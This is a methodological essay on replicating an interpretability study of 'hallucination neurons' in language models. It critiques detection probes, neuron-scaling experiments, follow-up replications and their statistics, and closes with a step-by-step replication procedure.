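Researchers can check a neuron study in three ways. They can rerun the original code on the original model and data, which can expose bugs, unreported settings and results that depended on one lucky run. This can't expose a bad design, because a flawed comparison will give the same wrong answer again. They can also repeat the procedure with new data, and usually with new code or another model, to see whether the finding depends on details that shouldn't matter. Finally, they can test the same claim with a different method. A success there is the most convincing of the three, but a failure is the hardest to interpret, because the new method may be at fault.

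The December 2025 study of hallucination neurons by Gao and colleagues is a good case to work through because its code is public and at least three other groups repeated or tested parts of it within a year.

### The original study

Gao and colleagues' detection claim is that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's feed-forward neurons, which they call H-Neurons, predict whether an answer is a hallucination (a plausible falsehood). Their control claim is that the same neurons make the model too compliant, so that it goes along with false premises or harmful requests.

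The researchers studied six models from Mistral, Google and Meta, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. For the trivia questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, GPT-4o marked the tokens in the response that gave the answer. The researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a sparse probe to distinguish the answer tokens of hallucinated responses from everything else. This labelling discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active for answers in general or text in general. The H-Neurons are the neurons to which the probe gave positive weights, about 35 in Gemma 3 4B and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B.

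(The paper's text gives the label 1 to hallucinated answers, but its printed formula gives it to faithful ones. Someone who followed the formula would select the wrong neurons, and the released code is the obvious place to check.)

To test the probe, the researchers took one new response per question and kept equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For comparison, they also trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with H-Neurons first and random neurons second. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and the last set contains questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

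| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
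| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-Neurons outperform random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The probe was trained only on TriviaQA, so its success on biomedical questions is good evidence that it detects hallucinations. The H-Neurons did worse only in Llama 3.1 8B on invented entities, where they scored 43.1 per cent, below both random neurons and guessing. Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that H-Neurons consistently beat random ones in all models and settings.

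Invented entities are a peculiar test because the only faithful response to a question about a made-up medicine, for example, is some form of "I don't know", which reads quite differently from a confident answer. That may be why random neurons reached 80.9 per cent in Mistral 7B. The random neurons are also a weak comparison, because they match the H-Neurons only in number and most neurons in a large model contribute very little to any given answer.

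#### The scaling experiment

To test whether H-Neurons control the model's behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured compliance on four benchmarks. FalseQA contains questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats. FaithEval supplies a misleading passage. A sycophancy test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer after being told "I don't think that's right." The last benchmark wraps 390 forbidden questions in prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

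Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling factor, increasing the factor from 0 to 3 raised compliance by seven to nine points. The curves weren't always smooth, and on the sycophancy test Gemma 3 4B became more compliant at first and then less.

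This experiment had no random-neuron control. The paper uses random neurons only in the detection test, so it doesn't show how much scaling 35 other neurons would have changed compliance. A control matters here because damage alone can make a model more compliant, as random masks did in the refusal audit by Eswar and colleagues.

The best evidence that the result isn't just due to damage is that suppressing the neurons lowered compliance and amplifying them raised it, whereas damage should shift compliance in the same direction both times. The FaithEval result is also hard to explain by damage, since a model has to understand the misleading passage to follow it. But compliance would also rise or fall with the scaling of any set of neurons whose outputs happen to push towards or away from it, and only tests on random sets could show how large that effect usually is.

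The researchers also used an intervention to choose the neurons. They set the strength of the probe's penalty to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the H-Neurons suppressed. Because this search selected for good TriviaQA performance under suppression, that performance is no evidence that suppression leaves other abilities intact. They didn't use the compliance benchmarks here, so the selection doesn't directly inflate the main result.

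### A replication with five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues repeated the study in September 2026 with Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They also proposed five checks that any claim about a sparse set of neurons should pass. The table gives each check's threshold for concern and Gemma's results on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, in that order.

| Diagnostic | Raises a concern if | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
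|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one | over about 30% | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| 2. Average overlap between sets selected from resampled training data | below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| 3. Share of selected neurons that a dense probe also ranks at the top | below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| 4. Effect of intervening, compared with random neurons in the same layers | no difference | small difference (TriviaQA only) |
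| 5. Overlap between sets found on other datasets and models | near zero | 4, 1 and 0 neurons shared between pairs of datasets |

Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had a close partner outside the selected set, so the probe could have selected different neurons and predicted hallucinations nearly as well.

The dense probe in the third check uses the penalty $\lambda\sum_j\theta_j^2$ instead of the sparse probe's $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the prediction needs a combined weight of 2. The sparse penalty is the same for weights of 2 and 0 as for weights of 1 and 1, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The dense penalty is $4\lambda$ for the first option and $2\lambda$ for the second, so the dense probe splits the weight evenly. With ten identical neurons, each would get a weight of 0.2, and a less useful neuron with no partners and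 a weight of 0.5 would outrank all ten. Given the correlations in the first check, one would therefore expect low agreement between the two probes, so the two checks are better treated as a single piece of evidence.

The result of the second check is better than it sounds. For sets of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that two sets share about six, out of 348,160 candidates, so the probe is selecting those neurons for a real reason. Cavus and colleagues concede that their thresholds are rules of thumb, and 0.7 is strict, because two resampled training sets share only about 40 per cent of the original questions.

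For the fifth check, the researchers calculated how likely the shared neurons would be if each set were drawn at random from the whole model. That makes almost any overlap look impressive, since a single shared neuron gives $p=0.0001$. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the probe would be a fairer comparison, because a probe may favour neurons with large, variable contributions whatever the labels are. The probe selected neuron 4146 of layer 16 in Gemma on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again in MedGemma. The researchers suggest it for future experiments but did not test it alone.

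These diagnostics show that the selected neurons aren't unique as predictors, but a neuron correlated with a selected one may still affect the model's output differently. Intervening on the correlated neurons too would settle whether it does. Cavus and colleagues propose this experiment but leave it for later work.

### The replication by the same standards

A replication is also a study, and this one has problems of its own.

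Gemma and MedGemma are so closely related that they count as little more than one model, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also write that the original accuracy gains of 0.149, 0.150 and 0.110 came from "a different model family", but those are the original study's gains for Gemma 3 4B (14.9, 15.0 and 11.0 points in the first three columns of the table above). The replication therefore used one of the original models, so it is a closer repeat than they claim and a weaker test of whether the result generalizes.

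They also report that their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but this compares two different quantities. The original gain is accuracy with H-Neurons minus accuracy with random neurons. The replication's gain is the AUROC (the chance that the probe gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one) minus 0.5. Even for the same probe, the second number is usually larger. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.811 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 73 per cent, so the gain over guessing is 23 points rather than 31. Subtracting the accuracy of random neurons instead of 50 per cent would reduce it further.

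The published numbers are enough for a fairer comparison. The original test sets were balanced, so accuracy on them is equivalent to the balanced accuracy that Cavus and colleagues also report. The original probe was trained only on TriviaQA, so its results on the other two datasets should be compared with those of the replication's TriviaQA probe.

| Gemma 3 4B, probe trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
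|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, accuracy | 76.9% | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| Cavus and colleagues, balanced accuracy | 71.2% | 78.1% | 65.3% |

On this reading, the replication did worse than the original on two datasets and better on one. Detection still replicates, but it isn't stronger than in the original. The replication's own numbers also aren't very steady. Two separate runs of the same analysis on NQ-Open, reported in different tables, gave AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.702.

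The labels also differ in how they treat refusals. Both studies required all ten responses to a question to agree, although Cavus and colleagues describe their labels as stricter because of this rule. But the original excluded questions that the model declined to answer, while the replication counts a refusal as an incorrect response. If the model replies "I don't know" ten times, the replication labels this a hallucination, though it is closer to the opposite. Its probe may therefore partly detect refusals.

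#### What the intervention measured

To test whether the selected neurons control the model's behavior, the replication zeroed or doubled them and measured how many questions the model answered correctly. The original claim was about compliance, so the replication tested a different claim.

| Share of answers correct | Selected neurons zeroed | No change | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
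|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA (9 neurons) | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ (7 neurons) | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect "beyond" that of random neurons. Their McNemar test ($p<0.001$) compares suppression with the *unmodified* model, 0.472 against 0.496. Supporting the claim would require testing 0.472 against 0.482, the score for random neurons, and they report no such test. If the random figure also comes from zeroing, as the text suggests, zeroing random neurons lowered the score by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected ones. In MedGemma, random neurons changed the score by 1.8 points and the selected ones by 0.9, in opposite directions.

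The direction of the effect also fits the original claim poorly. Removing neurons that promote hallucination should, if anything, make answers more accurate, but accuracy fell. It also fell when the neurons were doubled, so the interventions seem more likely to disrupt the model in general than to control hallucination. The original claim could still hold if removing the neurons made the model less compliant and so more likely to say "I don't know", which the replication marks as wrong. Counting the refusals would show whether this happened.

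The p-values are also doubtful. In MedGemma, a gap of 0.9 points on 500 questions is a net change of four or five answers. Even if five answers got worse and none got better, the exact McNemar test would give $p=0.0625$, yet the reported value is 0.026. The researchers probably got this value by pooling the results from five random seeds into 2,500 pairs. If the questions had been different for each seed, the scores would have varied by about two percentage points between seeds. In Gemma they varied by 0.3 to 0.4, so the questions were almost certainly the same for every seed, and the 2,500 pairs aren't independent.

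### How many questions the comparison needs

A power calculation, done before the experiment, would have shown how large it had to be. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. In a paired comparison, let $d$ be the difference in accuracy and $\psi$ the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The number of questions required at the 0.05 level is about

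$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

Cavus and colleagues report a difference of 2.4 points between suppression and the unmodified model. They give only averages, so the share of answers that changed has to be assumed. If it is 6 per cent, the formula gives a required sample of 815 questions, in which about 34 answers would go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. With 500 questions, the power is about 59 per cent, so a study would miss a real effect of this size about two times in five.

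| Share of answers that change | Questions to detect 2.4 points | Questions to detect 1.0 point |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 410 | about 2,350 |
| 6% | about 815 | about 4,700 |
| 10% | about 1,360 | about 7,850 |

The right-hand column matters more because the gap between selected and random neurons in Gemma is one point. With 500 questions, the chance of detecting that gap is about 15 per cent, so a replicator who found no significant difference would have learned very little. Even with 4,700 questions, a replicator could only distinguish the H-Neurons from one particular random set. A claim about random neurons in general also needs at least 19 random sets.

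### Repeating the study in other fields

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*) tested whether neurons that signal hallucination in one field also do so in another. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe per field on trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and software vulnerabilities, then tested every probe on every field. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a probe was tested on its own field and 0.563 when it was tested on a different one. They conclude that each kind of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons.

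This seems to contradict the original and the replication, in which a probe trained on trivia worked well on biomedical questions. The likely reason is the task format. TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ all require short factual answers in free text. In the study by Vaddi and Vaddi, only the trivia set does. In the others, the model chooses among options or assigns a label, such as the sentiment of a sentence about a company. Transfer between fields was best from science to law (0.722) and from law to science (0.698). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both involve structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these are the only two sets in which the model picks an answer from four or five written options. Asking the trivia questions in multiple-choice form would help separate the effect of subject from that of format.

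Whether a wrong sentiment label counts as a hallucination is also doubtful. The study is good evidence that a detector built on trivia shouldn't go into a product that does other tasks, but weaker evidence about kinds of knowledge.

Vaddi and Vaddi also repeated the scaling experiment in three models and added the random-neuron control that the original lacks. They scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 on 200 held-out questions per field and measured the rate of wrong answers. Zeroing the H-Neurons changed this rate by 0.19 percentage points ($p=0.316$), tripling them changed it by 0.06 points, and scaling random neurons changed it by about zero.

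Effects this small make a large influence on factual errors unlikely, provided the intervention worked as intended. The study has no positive control to show that it did. A natural control would have been to test whether the same code raised compliance on FalseQA, as it did in the original study. An increase there would have made the null result for factual errors much more convincing. The study also departs slightly from the original method by not dividing each neuron's score by the length of the layer's output.

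### Testing the claim by other means

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, departed further from the original design. They used three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B, examined one layer at a time, and ranked neurons by how well each one alone separated hallucinated from correct answers. If hallucination depends on a few special neurons, those neurons should predict it better than random neurons.

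Selected neurons outperformed random ones only when the probe could use fewer than about 50 neurons, and by about 300 the two did equally well. In Llama, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.863, and 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.859. A sparse probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons of a single layer, whereas Cavus and colleagues found nine in a whole model on TriviaQA. The number of "hallucination neurons" evidently depends heavily on the amount of data and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

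The detection figures pool four sets of medical questions with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, hallucinated on 74 per cent of one set of exam questions and on 5 per cent of a set about research abstracts. A detector could therefore score well just by identifying which set a question came from. The published counts imply that such a detector would reach an AUROC of 0.77 in Meditron, where the real probe reached 0.80. The corresponding figures are 0.76 and 0.77 in PMC-LLaMA, 0.72 and 0.81 in BioMistral, and 0.67 and 0.86 in Llama. Almost any few hundred neurons can probably be used to distinguish exam questions from questions about abstracts, so the finding that random neurons do as well as selected ones is nearly worthless in Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, and more interesting in the other two.

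This problem doesn't affect the intervention results, because they compare the same questions under different edits. Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on the researchers' scale, and changing random neurons moved it by 0.008. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of 16 McNemar tests, one for each combination of model and dataset, was significant after correction. Vankadaru and colleagues point out that several of those tests used fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and had little chance of finding an effect. The interval is more useful than the tests because it shows that choosing these neurons over random ones added at most about 0.01.

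Together, the follow-up studies make it unlikely that scaling a few such neurons has much effect on factual errors. But Gao and colleagues claimed control over compliance, not over factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi mention this difference, as do Vankadaru and colleagues. The compliance claim was the one in the original study that most needed a control experiment, and none of the three follow-ups measured compliance.

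### Replications elsewhere, and by AI agents

Interpretability has few replications, and some of the most instructive don't concern neurons. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examines a well-known result on how a model writes rhyming verse. In the original account, internal features at the line break represent the word the model plans to rhyme with. The replication used smaller open models and reproduced the shape of the original curve, but none of its probes found the planned words at the line break. The paper states that it reproduced the effect but not the mechanism.

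The replicators also had to guess at the settings, because the original paper gave no intervention strengths or baseline probabilities and its interactive figures had no numbers to copy. They warn about measures that an intervention can satisfy directly. If a researcher injects a word into the model and then counts how often that word appears, the model may be producing the word without any planning.

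Checking code and data takes time that reviewers rarely have, and AI agents could take over part of it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system of agents that read an interpretability study's paper, run its code and examine its data. The agents check whether the experiments fit together, whether the results can be reproduced and whether the findings generalise. They agreed with human judges over 80 per cent of the time and raised 51 issues that the human reviewers had missed. This is promising for reruns, where a new result can be compared with the published one. Deciding what a study *should* have compared is harder to automate, and someone still has to confirm that each extra issue is real.

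### A procedure for replicators

The following order starts with the cheapest checks. A replicator can stop as soon as a result settles the claim in question.

1. **Read the paper with a calculator.** Check which two conditions each significance test compares, and whether the numbers agree with one another. Vaddi and Vaddi, for instance, give 917,000 neurons for Llama 3.1 8B, although 32 layers of 14,336 make 458,752. If a test compares the wrong conditions, the claim is unsupported but may still be true.
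2. **Recompute the statistics from the released answers.** This takes minutes. If the p-values change when repeated seeds of one question count as a single cluster, the study was smaller than it looked.
3. **Rerun the code with several generation seeds.** If the result falls within the spread of the reruns, the published number is reproducible. If it doesn't, check the software and hardware before suspecting the researchers, since even a different graphics processor can change which directions a search finds.
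4. **Refit the selection.** With stored activations, a replicator can resample the training questions, change the penalty and shuffle the labels without generating any new text. Unstable sets rule out a claim about these neurons in particular and leave the detection claim intact. If shuffled labels produce many of the same neurons, the overlap between datasets means little.
5. **Reproduce the main intervention once, and read the outputs.** For H-Neurons, that means scaling by 3 on one compliance benchmark. If compliance doesn't rise, there is either a bug or no effect, and later null results will be uninterpretable until the replicator knows which.
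6. **Add random sets, matched on layer and activity.** On the benchmark of 390 forbidden questions, one run each for the unmodified model, the H-Neurons and 19 random sets comes to 8,190 short answers, which is affordable for a small model. If the random sets raise compliance just as much, the effect is real but has nothing to do with the selection.
7. **Freeze everything and test fresh questions.** Take the number of questions from a power calculation for the difference between selected and random neurons. If the effect shrinks, the original was partly selection on the outcome. If the interval is narrow and includes zero, the effect is too small to matter, and if it is wide, the test was too small.
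8. **Intervene on the correlated partners.** If they work as well as the selected neurons, the behaviour depends on a group, and the published list is a sample from it. If they don't, the original neurons have a much better claim to be special.
9. **Run the whole procedure on models from other families.** Failure limits the claim to the original models without refuting it there.
10. **Test the claim by other means.** Do this last, when the earlier results have shown what there is to explain.

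Most of the early steps can't be replicated from a paper alone. Gao and colleagues have published code for sampling the responses, extracting the answer tokens, measuring the neurons' contributions and training the probe. When GPT-4o marks the answers and judges the results, the marked answers and verdicts also need to be public, because the model's provider can change or withdraw it. Cavus and colleagues say in one place that they will release their code upon acceptance and in another that it is already available.

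*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of attention heads in GPT-2, is a good example to follow. Its released files record the device, the software versions, every random seed, the number of examples in each split, 1,000 control draws, and the effect of every head, not just the selected ones. They also include the log-probability of each example for every baseline. The equivalent for a neuron study is the list of target neurons with their scores, the exact prompts and scaling factors, the random sets, and every answer with and without the intervention. Readers could have used those files to compare 0.472 with 0.482 quickly.
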